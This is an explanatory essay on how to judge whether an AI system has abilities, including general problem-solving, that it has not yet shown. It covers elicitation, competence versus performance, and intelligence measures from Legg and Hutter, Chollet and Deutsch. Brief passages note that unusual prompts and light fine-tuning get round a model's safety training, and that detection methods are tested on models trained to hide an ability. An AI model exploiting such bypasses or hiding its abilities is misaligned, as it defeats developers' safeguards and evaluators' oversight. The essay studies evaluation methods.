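# Judging whether an AI system has general problem-solving ability that it has not yet shown

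## What does it mean to say an AI system has an ability it has not shown?

In 2026, one AI model scored very differently on the same set of games after a change to its memory settings, though the model itself had not changed. One interpretation is that the model could play at the higher level all along, but the poorer settings kept it from doing so. Researchers call this a latent ability, meaning one that a system has but does not show under the conditions tried so far. A demonstrated ability is one that the system has already shown in a recorded test or in use. The case can also be described without a latent ability, by saying that the skill belonged only to the model combined with a better memory and never to the model alone.

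An AI system's ability, or capability, is what it would reliably succeed at under stated conditions. This includes cases nobody has tried, so a claim about ability goes beyond what the system has done to date. The most ambitious claim of this kind is that a system has general problem-solving ability, meaning that it could take on problems of almost any sort and find new solutions, including to problems nobody has yet given it. That claim is easier to judge once it is clear what it means for a system to have a single ability, such as adding two numbers.

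### How developers build a model, and what a test score records

A large language model is a mathematical function. It takes a list of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a score for every token in its vocabulary. A further step turns those scores into probabilities for the next token. To write a paragraph, software repeatedly picks a token, adds it to the list and runs the function again.

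*Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), describes the stages in which developers set the function's parameters. The parameters start out random, and in pretraining a program adjusts them over as many as trillions of tokens of text to improve the predictions. The resulting base model can continue a text, but it has not been trained to follow instructions or reason at length. Developers then fine-tune it, which means continuing its training on a comparatively small set of examples, such as questions paired with good answers. Pretraining a large commercial model may take months, while fine-tuning one for a new task typically takes minutes to hours. Later rounds of training reward answers that people prefer, or answers that a program confirms are correct, as in mathematics and coding.

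Hardly anyone uses a model without a harness, the software that controls what input the model gets, what information is saved and which tools it can use. Memory depends largely on the harness. A model's long-term knowledge is in its parameters, which only training changes, and its working memory is the text it is processing. For anything from an hour ago to affect the next answer, the harness has to include it in that text.

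In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) supply a useful vocabulary for describing tests of an ability. A tester picks some queries (pairs of numbers to add, say) and a rule for what counts as success. Everything else, including the wording of the prompt, the method of picking tokens and the surrounding software, is part of the background conditions. A benchmark is a fixed set of queries with a fixed way of adding up the successes. A score therefore records how often one model succeeded on those queries under one set of background conditions. Most abilities that people care about have no benchmark, so researchers guess at them from scores on tests of other things.

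The line between a model and its background is partly a matter of convention. Harding and Sharadin count only the core function as the model, but they allow that software which stays the same through every evaluation may as well count as part of it, and that a sufficiently elaborate harness amounts to a new model. In the textbook's example of the card game Hanabi, adding explicit reasoning and verification steps turned failed coordination into reasonable play. So "this model can play Hanabi inside that harness" may be true even if "this model can play Hanabi" is false.

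When testers suspect that a score is too low, they try to bring out the system's best performance through prompting, tools, repeated attempts or training. This is called elicitation. The elicitation gap is the difference between the score under ordinary conditions and the score after elicitation.

### Competence and performance

The idea that someone can have an ability without fully showing it is much older than language models. Noam Chomsky's *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965) distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, the use of that language in concrete situations. Performance directly reflects competence only in an idealised speaker who has no memory limits, is never distracted and makes no slips. Real speech is full of false starts and changes of plan, so linguists have to infer from it the rules that the speaker has mastered.

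Performance can overstate or understate competence. In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) give the example of a student who cheats and gets a high mark without knowing the subject, and another who knows the subject but panics and fails. An examiner who sees only their scripts will misjudge how well each student knows the subject.

Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applied the distinction to machines. When a machine fails where a person succeeds, the failure may reflect a deep difference in what the two can do, or only a superficial constraint on the machine showing what it can do. Firestone argued that research comparing people with machines had neglected this distinction, and that a "species-fair" comparison has to even out the constraints first. Chomsky's definition needs some adjustment for machines,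 since whether they have "knowledge" is open to dispute. Millière and Rathkopf avoid the word, defining performance as how closely a system's behaviour matches some standard of success on a task, and competence as the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions.

Millière and Rathkopf complain that researchers apply the distinction between ability and performance to language models almost exclusively in one direction. When a model scores well, researchers check whether it had the answers in its training data or used a shortcut, but when it scores badly, they seldom check whether something hid an ability it has, as panic can in a person. Psychologists who test people check for both. Unless the difference can be justified, Millière and Rathkopf see it as a sign of anthropocentric bias, which is roughly the habit of holding models to human standards without good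 grounds.

Lakretz and colleagues found that people beat language models at keeping subjects and verbs in agreement across deeply nested clauses. But the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received only the sentences. When Lampinen put a few worked examples into the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better, even on sentences nested more deeply than any the people had been tested on. Small networks that learn modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) can also have an ability that their test scores do not reveal. Such a network can form a circuit that solves the problem in general and still do badly on new sums for a while, because answers it memorised earlier interfere until further training removes them.

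A second form of the bias affects how people judge successes. Someone may accept that a model gets sums right but still deny that it can add, because people add differently. Millière and Rathkopf call this mechanistic chauvinism. They think the test should be whether the method is general. A general procedure for addition counts as competence even if no human would use it, whereas a giant table of memorised sums does not, because it fails on any sum it doesn't contain.

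The opposite error is anthropomorphism, reading human traits into a model's output too readily. Van Duijn and colleagues consider this tendency deeply ingrained, including among researchers. In an interview that Inframethodology's *Performance and Competence* discusses, the roboticist Rodney Brooks explains why it misleads. When a person can do one intellectually demanding task, we can reasonably assume they can do many others, because we have long experience with people. We have no comparable basis for assuming this about machines.

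The one-sided suspicion is partly justified, because a model may have seen the exam questions in training on a scale that no student could match. That makes a high mark weaker evidence of ability, but it doesn't make a low mark stronger evidence that the ability is missing. If someone blames a student's low mark on nerves, a school can fairly expect the mark to go up when she sits the exam in a quiet room. Similarly, anyone who blames a model's low mark on an obstacle should be able to name the obstacle, remove it and get a better result. Otherwise the explanation is only an excuse. Lampinen met this standard with the nested sentences by identifying the obstacle, removing it and getting a different result.

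### Ability as success when the model "tries"

Harding and Sharadin try to make "ideal conditions" more precise. They think most practitioners use a simple definition: a model can do X if there are some background conditions under which it reliably does X. This definition handles the panicking student, because failing under one set of conditions doesn't rule out succeeding under others. But it doesn't exclude the cheat, who gets the right answers without having the ability. In their running example, a man named Kevin correctly sorts some Ming vases from forgeries. His perfect score is no evidence that he can spot a forgery if he has seen those same vases before with their labels, or if he is really sorting them by condition and the forgeries happen to be the battered ones. A clearer case is a model instructed to output 57 whatever the question. Asked for the sum of 23 and 34, it gives the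 right answer without doing any addition.

Their repair draws on an old idea in philosophy, that a person can do something if she would do it if she tried. On this conditional analysis, a model can do X if, under some background conditions, the following holds reliably across queries: if the best explanation of the model's output is that it is directed at X, then the model succeeds at X. "Trying" is their shorthand for the output being best explained this way, and it implies no will or effort.

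Harding and Sharadin propose to test whether a model is "trying" to do a task by altering the input and observing how the output responds. A model is trying to add if its answer changes whenever the sum changes and stays the same when only the wording does. Its answer to "What is 23 + 34?" should change if the tester replaces 23 with 24, but not if the tester rewords the question as "What is the sum of 23 and 34?" The model instructed to output 57 fails this test because its answer stays the same when the numbers change. A model instructed to give a random number between 50 and 60 also fails, even when it happens to output 57, because rephrasing the question may produce a different number. The test does not require correct answers, so a model whose sums were always one too low would pass, and would count as trying to add and failing. The tester discards the outputs that fail the test and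 calculates the success rate among the rest. If very few are left, the result deserves little confidence.

Harding and Sharadin's analysis helps explain how a model can refuse a task it is able to do. Developers use human ratings to train models not to produce hate speech, for example, yet unusual prompts get round this training and a little further fine-tuning undoes it. On their analysis, the training made the model attempt hate speech less often but barely changed how often an attempt would succeed. The same distinction applies to ordinary prompting techniques. Worked examples at the start of a prompt help get the model to attempt the right task, whereas an instruction to reason step by step makes an attempt more likely to succeed.

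A problem arises when the if-clause never comes true. Suppose the training against hate speech worked so well that no prompt could make the model attempt it. Most people would then say that the ability was gone. But it might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, and Harding and Sharadin are unsure whether that statement even has a definite truth value. Philosophers know the difficulty from human cases, such as a person who is able to dance but gets so nervous when she tries to that she only flails about. One amendment is to require some other action within her reach that would result in her dancing if she tried it instead. For a language model, "within reach" could mean that the model has a fair probability of producing text that counts as the action.

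An easier case is a filter that blocks every harmful output. The model keeps its general ability, but the product that combines the model and the filter lacks it.

Two other problems bear more directly on abilities that nobody has seen. The first is that the behavioural test needs changes that are irrelevant to the task, and for some tasks, such as translation, practically any change is relevant. This seems worse for general problem-solving, because the task could be any problem, which makes it hard to say what an irrelevant change would be. The second problem comes from the words "some background conditions". Success under one set of conditions is enough to establish an ability, but failure under any number of others doesn't rule it out, so a tester who has tried forty prompts without success has shown only that those forty don't work.

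### Probabilities instead of answers

Whatever the task, a language model computes probabilities for the next token given the text so far, and these imply a probability for any whole sentence. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, suggest that these probabilities are a natural place to look for a model's competence, if the distinction between competence and performance applies to models at all. Performance is then what the model answers when prompted. Looking for competence in the probabilities does not depend on finding the right question.

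A direct measurement on the words "The keys to the cabinet" compares the probabilities the model gives to "are" and "is" as the next word. If "are" is more probable, the model's predictions respect the agreement between the verb and "keys", despite the singular noun in between. In the prompted version, a researcher quotes the same words and asks the model which word is most likely to come next. This is a different and harder task because the model must also handle a question about language.

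Hu and Levy compared the two methods on six models, three from the Flan-T5 family and three from OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 series. The tasks ranged from predicting the last word of a sentence to choosing between "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied". Direct measurement nearly always gave the best results, and the two methods agreed less the further the task was from next-word prediction. A wrong answer to a question about grammar is therefore weak evidence that the model hasn't learned the grammar. The gap may be different for today's models, since the ones tested were small or early. Worked examples, which the prompts didn't include, might have narrowed it.

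The linguist Roni Katzir rejects the distinction for language models. A person who stumbles over a sentence can recover with more time, but he argues that a model's next-word probabilities follow strictly from its parameters and the preceding text, so "further time and resources are of no use". That is a fair point about a single pass through the model, but some models now do benefit from more time. Millière and Rathkopf cite models whose results on hard mathematics and science questions improve when testers let them write out more intermediate reasoning. They also describe an experimental model, Huginn-0125, that can repeat its internal processing a variable number of times before it produces a word. In one test sentence, somebody put glow sticks in mason jars and had to get larger jars because the ____ were too big. With the same parameters and the same sentence, the model favoured "jars"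 after a few repetitions and the correct answer, "glow sticks", after more.

Hu and Levy's proposal works well for grammar because the right answer is a short string that researchers can compare with a wrong one. The solution to an unfamiliar problem may take several pages and can be written in many ways, so no single probability measures a model's ability to find it. Hu and Levy recommend prompting for open-ended responses such as step-by-step reasoning. Companies can also withhold the probabilities, as OpenAI did when it removed access to most of them for one of its models. Researchers therefore mostly have to look for evidence of unseen problem-solving ability by changing the test conditions or the model.

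### Three strengths of "latent"

What "latent" means depends heavily on which of those a researcher has to change. For example, three people might not be speaking French for different reasons. Anne is fluent but has her mouth full. Ben learned it at school and would need two weeks of practice. Carla has never heard a word of it but could learn it in a few years. All three could speak French in some sense, but only Anne could do so without further practice or study.

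The strongest claim about a model, like the claim about Anne, is that it already has the ability and would show it under other running conditions. A different prompt, memory, tool or allowance of thinking time would bring the ability out without any change to the model's parameters. This is the sense that fits the conditional analysis.

A weaker claim is that the ability is available after a little training. Harding and Sharadin point out that fine-tuning, strictly speaking, produces a second model, which may be able to do things the first could not. They still accept light fine-tuning as indirect evidence. If a tiny amount of computing, relative to the original training, produces reliable success, the ability was probably there beforehand. They suggest that the amount of computing needed could even measure how hard the ability is to elicit.

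The weakest claim is that a model could learn to do something with a lot of training. Carla's French is an example. The claim may well be true of many models and abilities, and we learn more from it about the training method than about the model as it stands. Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues (2026) call an ability "latent" only if prompting, or direct intervention on a model's internal activity, can bring it out, and "absent" if the model needs explicit training to acquire it.

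Their measurements include a clear case of an ability that a model already had. Qwen1.5-7B, a base model with about seven billion parameters, got 9.2% right on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, when the prompt requested only the final answer. When the prompt encouraged step-by-step reasoning, it got 64.4% right, an elicitation gap of 55 percentage points with no additional training. The same change of prompt helped much less on MATH, a harder set of problems, where the score rose from 8.0% to 17.9%. So the method does not work equally well on everything, and the abilities it elicits depend on what the model learned in pretraining.

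A newer base model, Qwen3-4B-Base, shows how one system can have an ability in one sense and lack it in another. On OlympiadBench, a collection of competition-level problems, it scored 19.7% with the step-by-step prompt that Balasubramanian and colleagues used. That score is only a floor, because a better prompt might raise it. The version that had been through its developers' later training scored 39.8%, so the base model can solve about two in five of the problems with further training, though not with that prompt alone. Whether that makes the ability more like Ben's French or more like Carla's depends on how much training it took. We can't tell that from the two scores, nor whether the training released a skill that the base model already had or taught it a new one.

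## What counts as general problem-solving, and could behaviour ever establish it?

General problem-solving, unlike addition, has no agreed standard for what counts as success. A system might count as a general problem-solver if it performs well on almost every kind of task, learns new things quickly, or can work out an explanation for anything. In practice, a system can meet one of these criteria without meeting the others, and the criteria lead to different views of how much a test could ever reveal.

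### Performance in every environment

The computer scientists Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, collected psychologists' definitions of intelligence and found that, at their core, they define it as how well an agent achieves goals across a wide range of environments. An agent is anything that takes actions, and an environment is anything that responds to them. The environment sends the agent an observation and a numerical reward, and the agent replies with an action. In one of their examples, someone repeatedly tosses two coins and the agent guesses how many heads will come up, winning a dollar for each correct guess. If the coins are fair, the best policy is always to guess one head. If they were biased, an intelligent agent would eventually notice and change its guess.

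Almost any game, puzzle or test fits this format. Legg and Hutter therefore define an agent's intelligence as its total performance across every environment that a computer program can describe:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

Υ (upsilon) is the intelligence score and π is the agent. E is the set of all environments that a program can describe and whose rewards never add up to more than 1, and μ is one of them. V is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in μ. K(μ), the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a very short program can print it, whereas a long random string has high complexity because it has no pattern that a short program could use. The term 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with each extra bit of complexity,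 so an environment that takes 30 bits to describe counts for about a thousandth as much as one that takes 20. Σ adds up the weighted rewards across all the environments in E.

Infinitely many environments can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give more weight to the simple ones because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. IQ tests rely on it too. After 2, 4, 6, 8 the expected answer is 10, although a more complicated formula fits those four numbers just as well and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the weights.

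With these weights, Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov, gets a very low score. Chess is a single environment with a small weight, and the machine can do nothing in the others. A crude program that just records which actions have worked scores higher, because almost every environment has some regularity it can exploit.

Nobody can calculate Υ exactly. To confirm that a program is the shortest one, a tester would have to rule out every shorter program, and there is no general method for telling whether a program that is still running will ever stop. The sum also has infinitely many terms. A real test could only estimate Υ from a sample of environments, using some substitute for K. Legg and Veness concede in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) that building a practical test this way is not straightforward. The weights also depend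 on the programming language. In a language with chess built in, chess would have a very short description and so a large weight.

Legg and Hutter compare testing for general intelligence to testing for randomness. An infinite sequence is random if it has no significant regularity. A mathematician can check for many regularities but never for all of them, so a sequence that passes every check may still have a pattern. Defining "random" as "passes these checks" would make things worse, because somebody could then construct a patterned sequence that counted as random. By the same reasoning, success on a finite set of tests can be good evidence of general intelligence but can't define it.

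### Efficiency in learning

Legg and Hutter's score does not depend on how an agent acquired its skill. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, the AI researcher Chollet (2019) thinks that this history is essential, because developers can produce skill at a task by building in knowledge of it or supplying enormous amounts of practice. He imagines a program that stores situations with the right response to each, and handles any new situation by using the response stored for the most similar one. With unlimited examples, it could master any given video game but would still be useless at everything else.

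OpenAI Five, an AI system, beat top human players at the video game Dota 2 after 45,000 years' worth of play. When OpenAI let the public play against it, people who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it within days. It had also learned only a restricted version of the game, with 16 of the more than 100 characters.

Chollet therefore defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. For each task, his formula multiplies the skill a system reaches by how much generalisation the task demands, then divides by the sum of the system's prior knowledge and experience. He averages the result over a chosen range of tasks, giving more weight to those people value more. "Prior knowledge" covers only what is relevant to the task, and "experience" covers only relevant information that is new to the system. If a fast learner has all it needs after ten lessons and a slow learner needs a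 hundred, the formula counts ten lessons of experience for the first and a hundred for the second, even if both sit through the whole course.

A task's demand for generalisation is how much the simplest rule that fits the practice examples must change to work on the test. Suppose a learner sees −0.75 labelled "false" and 0.15 labelled "true". The simplest rule is that positive numbers are true. This rule fails if the test includes −0.1 labelled "true", while a program that kept both examples and copied the label of the nearer one would succeed. If the simplest rule from practice is enough to pass the test, the task adds nothing to the intelligence score, however well the system performs.

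Chollet also describes levels of generalisation. A program that plays noughts and crosses by working through every possible position doesn't generalise at all, because no position is new to it. Local generalisation means handling new cases of a familiar task, such as telling cats from dogs in new photographs. Broad generalisation means coping with unforeseen situations across a whole field of activity, as a household robot would need to do to make coffee in any unfamiliar kitchen. Extreme generalisation means handling entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones. Chollet reserves the word "generality" for extreme generalisation within the range of human experience. At the higher levels, the task must be new to the developers as well as to the system, because otherwise the solution may be the developers' own.

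On this account, generality comes in degrees, and even people have a limited amount. Chollet compares it to physical fitness. The human body evolved for life on the savanna and can also climb Everest and swim the Channel, but no amount of fitness would help on the surface of Venus.

The formula uses Kolmogorov complexity, so nobody can calculate it exactly either. Chollet presents the definition as a useful guide for research, not as the only true definition of intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that intelligence is nothing more. The definition has still been influential. The ARC-AGI puzzle tests grew out of it, and *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

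### The power to create any explanation

The physicist David Deutsch holds that generality does not come in degrees. In an essay reproduced by the Oxford Martin School, he argues that AGI must be possible because computation is universal. A computer can in principle emulate the behaviour of any physical object in arbitrarily fine detail. Brains are physical objects, so a suitable program could do what a brain does.

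Being able to run any program is not enough for general problem-solving. The Deep Dish's review of Deutsch's book *The Beginning of Infinity* points out that a hacked Game Boy can do that but does not write poetry. People, unlike the Game Boy, can also come up with new explanations. Deutsch thinks that a system either has this ability or lacks it, and that one that has it can explain anything that can be explained. He thinks that setting a limit on what people could ever discover would be an appeal to the supernatural.

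The introduction to Deutsch's *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019) connects this view to the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that scientific theories are bold guesses that can be tested against evidence but are not derived from it. If he is right, a system that keeps getting better at extracting patterns from data is not gradually acquiring the ability to explain. Deutsch concluded that progress in AI is not progress in AGI, in a talk summarised in the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *Knowledge Creation and AI*.

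Chollet's observations about people count against this. People are good at finding the shortest route through a handful of points, but worse than a very simple rule at finding the longest. They fit flat shapes together easily, solid ones with difficulty and four-dimensional ones hardly at all. Deutsch's answer is that a person with a pencil, paper and enough time can carry out any calculation a computer can, in any number of dimensions. Chollet agrees that tools and teamwork extend what people can do, but he sees the gain as incremental and well short of universality. It is hard to imagine what would settle the matter, because an explanation that people could never grasp would refute Deutsch, but people would have trouble recognising it as an explanation.

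### One system, three verdicts

A system could perform at expert level on a thousand tasks, from reading X-rays to playing bridge, after long training on each. It might still need a million practice hands to play a new card game as well as a person does after an evening.

On Legg and Hutter's measure, the thousand skills barely matter. Suppose the shortest description of each task takes 2,000 bits. The combined weight of all thousand is then about 2^−1990, compared with 2^−20 for a single toy environment that takes 20 bits to describe. The system's score therefore depends almost entirely on how it copes with simple environments, where slow learning can greatly reduce its reward. One of Legg and Hutter's examples rewards an agent for alternating between two actions, and each reward is half the size of the one before. An agent that discovers the rule ten turns later than another collects about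 a thousandth as much. A slow learner can still do well in environments where rewards come later. The system would probably score above Deep Blue and below a quick learner, but the measure has no threshold at which a system becomes general.

Chollet would judge the system more harshly, because he would count against it all the training behind the thousand skills and the million hands of cards. A second system that reached the same thousand skills with a tenth of the experience and no more built-in knowledge would be far more intelligent by his definition, even if the two performed identically when tested.

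For Deutsch, a system is general if it can create new explanations, so neither the thousand skills nor the million hands would decide the question. If this system can create them, its slowness is a practical problem that faster hardware might fix. Another million tasks would bring a system without that ability no closer to being general.

### A machine that answers from a stored table

All three accounts leave open whether behaviour could ever prove that a system qualifies. In 1950 Alan Turing proposed calling a computer intelligent if judges who converse with it by text cannot tell it from a person. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block imagined a machine that would pass this test without any intelligence. Its programmers, given unlimited time, write out every sensible conversation that could fit into the test. When the judge types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation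 that begins with the exchange so far and prints the next line.

The philosopher Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing that produces it. Two systems could behave identically, whatever inputs they received, yet only one might be intelligent. In a later chapter, Block illustrates how much the cause of a movement can matter. The motions of a throw might, with a different mental cause, be a dance to shake off ants.

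Block's machine passes Harding and Sharadin's test for whether a model is "trying". Their model that always outputs 57 fails when the numbers in the sum change, but Block's machine has an entry for the changed sum as well.

One reply is that no such table could exist. Suppose the judge types only 100 words, from a vocabulary of 1,000. That allows 10^300 different sequences. Even if only one in 10^100 of them made sense, the table would need 10^200 entries, and the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. Any real machine that kept up such a conversation would have to generate its answers from something much more compact than a list. Block can accept this, because the argument was about what intelligence is, and it holds even if the machine is physically impossible. But a tester only examines physically possible machines, so broad success is good evidence that a system is doing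 more than looking things up. The evidence is weaker when the test is small, because a table needs only 1,000 entries to pass a published benchmark of 1,000 questions.

A second reply is that the table contains only what its programmers had already thought of, so if the judge asks for a proof that nobody has found, the machine can at best change the subject. Chollet similarly says that when an engineer solves an IQ puzzle and writes the solution into a program, the only intelligence at work is the engineer's. The table might contain the missing proof by luck, but that luck would not last through a series of new problems. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, also argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner workings, shows it to be unintelligent.

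Legg and Hutter would call a machine intelligent if it succeeded across a huge range of environments, even if they opened it up and found a gigantic lookup table. Block finds this conclusion absurd.

The disagreement is partly about whether performance is the ability itself or only evidence of it. *Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP uses a table of past observations and gets 83% of the test right. EQUATION uses Newton's formula, which ignores air resistance, and gets 76%. If understanding is performance, LOOK-UP understands falling objects better. If performance is only evidence of understanding, EQUATION may understand them better despite its lower score, because it represents how distance depends on time. The second view is more useful for a claim about unseen problems,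 because EQUATION can still give a sensible answer for a time that isn't in the table, while LOOK-UP has no answer.

Deutsch objects to defining general intelligence by outputs at all. In *Creative blocks*, which also contains the argument from physics, he maintains that nobody can specify what is distinctive about human brains in the way that programmers specify everything else a program does. The developer of a sorting program can state in advance the right output for any list. Nobody can do this for a new explanation, because whoever could write down the right output would already have the explanation. Outward behaviour can also mislead. Deutsch mentions apes that pick up useful habits from one another without understanding what the habits are for.

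David Deutsch says instead that we know people are general intelligences "by telling their story", meaning the history of the problems they chose to care about and the ideas they tried out and criticised. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* reports this as his response to a test that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had proposed for a future model.

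This is a good argument against fixed answer keys, but not against using behaviour as evidence, because people can often judge an explanation they could not have specified beforehand. Mathematicians, for example, can check proofs they could not have found. A system's "story" would also be behaviour, since it would reach us as text and records of what the system did, though these contain far more information than a test score.

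### Why there is no free lunch, and why that matters less than it seems

Some critics think general problem-solving is impossible, so no evidence could establish it. They often cite the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. It shows that any two optimisation algorithms do equally well on average over every possible problem, if all problems count equally.

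Imagine a learner who sees the first three digits of a four-digit binary sequence and has to guess the fourth. There are 16 possible sequences, and each opening, such as 000, is followed by 0 in one of them and by 1 in another. Every rule for guessing is therefore right for exactly 8 of the 16 sequences, so expecting a pattern to continue works no better than expecting it to break.

The result depends on giving all 16 sequences equal weight. In the real world some patterns are far more common than others, and a learner that expects them does better than chance. Chollet argues that our universe, with its particular laws of physics, is itself a specialised environment. Legg and Hutter answer that the theorem doesn't apply to their measure, because it gives simple environments more weight. The theorem does establish that every learner needs some assumptions about what it will meet. A learner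 with the right assumptions for our world would fail in a world where patterns reliably broke, but it doesn't need to work in such a world.

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, still use the theorem against definitions of AGI that claim to cover every task. They argue that if a system divides a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks, the share for each approaches zero. But not every task needs its own share, since a system that learns one procedure for addition can do infinitely many sums. They grant that training on several tasks can help when the tasks have a common structure, and can hurt when they compete for the same capacity. Researchers therefore have to measure how much a system loses by being general. The paper's slogan, that the AI which folds our proteins should not fold our laundry, may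 be sound engineering advice, but a system can be general without being the best at anything.

### The 2026 dispute

One of Goldfeder's co-authors is Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern machine learning. The same year their paper came out, the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues at UC San Diego, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, took almost the opposite position in a comment in *Nature*. They argued that current language models already have general intelligence.

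Erika Johnson sets out their case in an article for the university. They think general intelligence requires breadth across fields such as mathematics, language, science and practical reasoning, and depth within each. It doesn't require perfection or mastery of every task, because no person has either. It doesn't require a human-like design, because the brain is only one way to build a mind. It also doesn't require a body that can move, as the example of Stephen Hawking shows.

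The San Diego researchers propose to judge machines the way we judge people, by gathering increasingly demanding evidence. Their first tier is ordinary conversation at the level of the Turing test. Other researchers at the university found in 2025 that judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, more often than they did the actual people. The second tier includes gold-medal results in academic olympiads and PhD-level problems in several fields. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which the proposal doesn't require because few people ever achieve it. The researchers judged that the best models at the time had already passed the first two tiers.

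Goldfeder and colleagues think it is a mistake to compare AI with people, because people are not general either. Magnus Carlsen is perhaps the best human chess player ever, but an ordinary computer can easily beat him. In their view, he seems good at chess only because other people are so bad at it. Human abilities cover what mattered for survival, and we overlook the gaps because we can't perceive them.

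Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk had already objected that this argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a brain could learn anything computable if it had enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real brains have little of each, and so can deal with only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. Both claims can be true, because Hassabis and Musk are describing what a brain could do with unlimited resources, while Goldfeder and colleagues are describing what it can do in a lifetime.

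Neither paper requires useful intelligence to cover every possible task, or a machine to work like a person. They differ over the evidence. The San Diego authors accept good performance across many fields, and they say that demanding instant learning sets a standard we don't apply to individual people. Goldfeder and colleagues want to drop the term AGI and measure how fast a system picks up new and useful skills. The imagined expert at a thousand tasks could satisfy the San Diego authors if its tasks were varied enough, but it would not satisfy Goldfeder and colleagues.

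The San Diego paper's comparison with people also depends on how a skill was acquired, which an exam result doesn't record. As Brooks warned, we can infer less from one impressive result by a machine than from the same result by a person. Chollet's explanation is that nobody is born with such a skill, so a person who has it must be good at learning, whereas a machine may have acquired it another way. The breadth of current models partly makes up for this, since no table of stored answers could cover everything people ask them. But breadth can also come from training on many things, so an olympiad medal is stronger evidence of general ability if the model's developers can show that it needed little practice and that the problems were very different from any it had seen.

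## What follows from a success on a test, and what from a failure?

Success under one set of conditions can establish that a model has an ability, provided it had not already seen the answers. Failure under other conditions never quite rules the ability out, but it counts as evidence against it to the extent that the test would have brought the ability out if the model had it. Similarly, someone looking for a key can be fairly sure it is elsewhere after searching every drawer in the house, but not after only glancing at the kitchen table.

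### How much a failure should change a tester's mind

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes this exact. Let *p* be the probability, before the test, that the model has the ability, and let *d* be the probability that the method brings the ability out if it is there. Assume for now that a model without the ability never succeeds. After one failure, the probability that the model has the ability is:

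$$P(\text{ability} \mid \text{failure}) = \frac{(1-d)\,p}{(1-d)\,p + (1-p)}$$

Suppose *p* is 50%, so that 100 out of 200 models have the ability. A method that finds a latent ability 80% of the time will miss it in 20 of those 100. The 100 models without the ability also fail, so 20 of the 120 failures, or about 17%, come from models that have it. A method that finds it only 30% of the time will miss it in 70, so 70 of the 170 failures, or about 41%, come from models that have it. A failure with the second method therefore lowers the tester's estimate only slightly, from 50% to about 41%.

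Repeating the weaker method helps if the attempts fail for unrelated reasons. About five such failures would match one failure of the stronger method. But forty failed prompts that all omit the same necessary instruction are closer to one failure than to forty. Testers seldom know *d*. They can estimate it by trying the method on models deliberately trained to hide an ability, though a method that uncovers one kind of hidden ability may miss another.

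The assumption that no model succeeds without the ability matters just as much. If 10 of the 100 models without it pass because they memorised the answers, then 80 of the 90 successes with the stronger method come from models that have the ability, compared with only 30 of 40 with the weaker one. A poor method therefore makes both successes and failures less trustworthy.

A run of failures also puts an upper limit on the model's likely success rate. If each attempt had a 3% chance of success, independent of the others, 100 failures in a row would happen slightly less than 5% of the time. After 100 straight failures, a tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 3%. This is called the rule of three, because the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts. The rule gives slightly too high a limit for short runs. The exact limit is about 11% rather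 than 12% after 25 failures, and 26% rather than 30% after 10.

The limit applies only to the conditions of the test, and a different prompt may have a different success rate. A rate below 3% could also still be above zero, and even a 1% chance would be useful to anyone who can make a thousand attempts and check the answers.

### Successes that depend on a familiar task

A model can pass a test without having the ability if the test problems, or close variants of them, were in its training data. This is called contamination. A model can also rely on surface cues, such as a phrase that usually goes with subtraction. Researchers check for both by changing the problems in ways that should not affect anyone who has the ability.

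When GPT-4 was the leading model, Wu, Qiu and colleagues changed the rules of 11 tasks but kept the general method of solving them (*Reasoning or Reciting?*, 2023). One task was addition in base 9, which works like ordinary addition except that you carry at nine instead of ten, so 25 + 36 is 62 instead of 61. Another used ThonPy, a fictional programming language identical to Python except that it numbers the items in a list from 1 instead of 0. In a third, the model had to decide whether a chess opening was legal after the knights and bishops had swapped starting places.

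A model could fail such a task only because it had missed the change of rules. For each task, Wu and colleagues therefore added an easier question that depended on the new rule, such as which number follows 18 in base 9 (the answer is 20). A model that answers this correctly has at least registered the rule.

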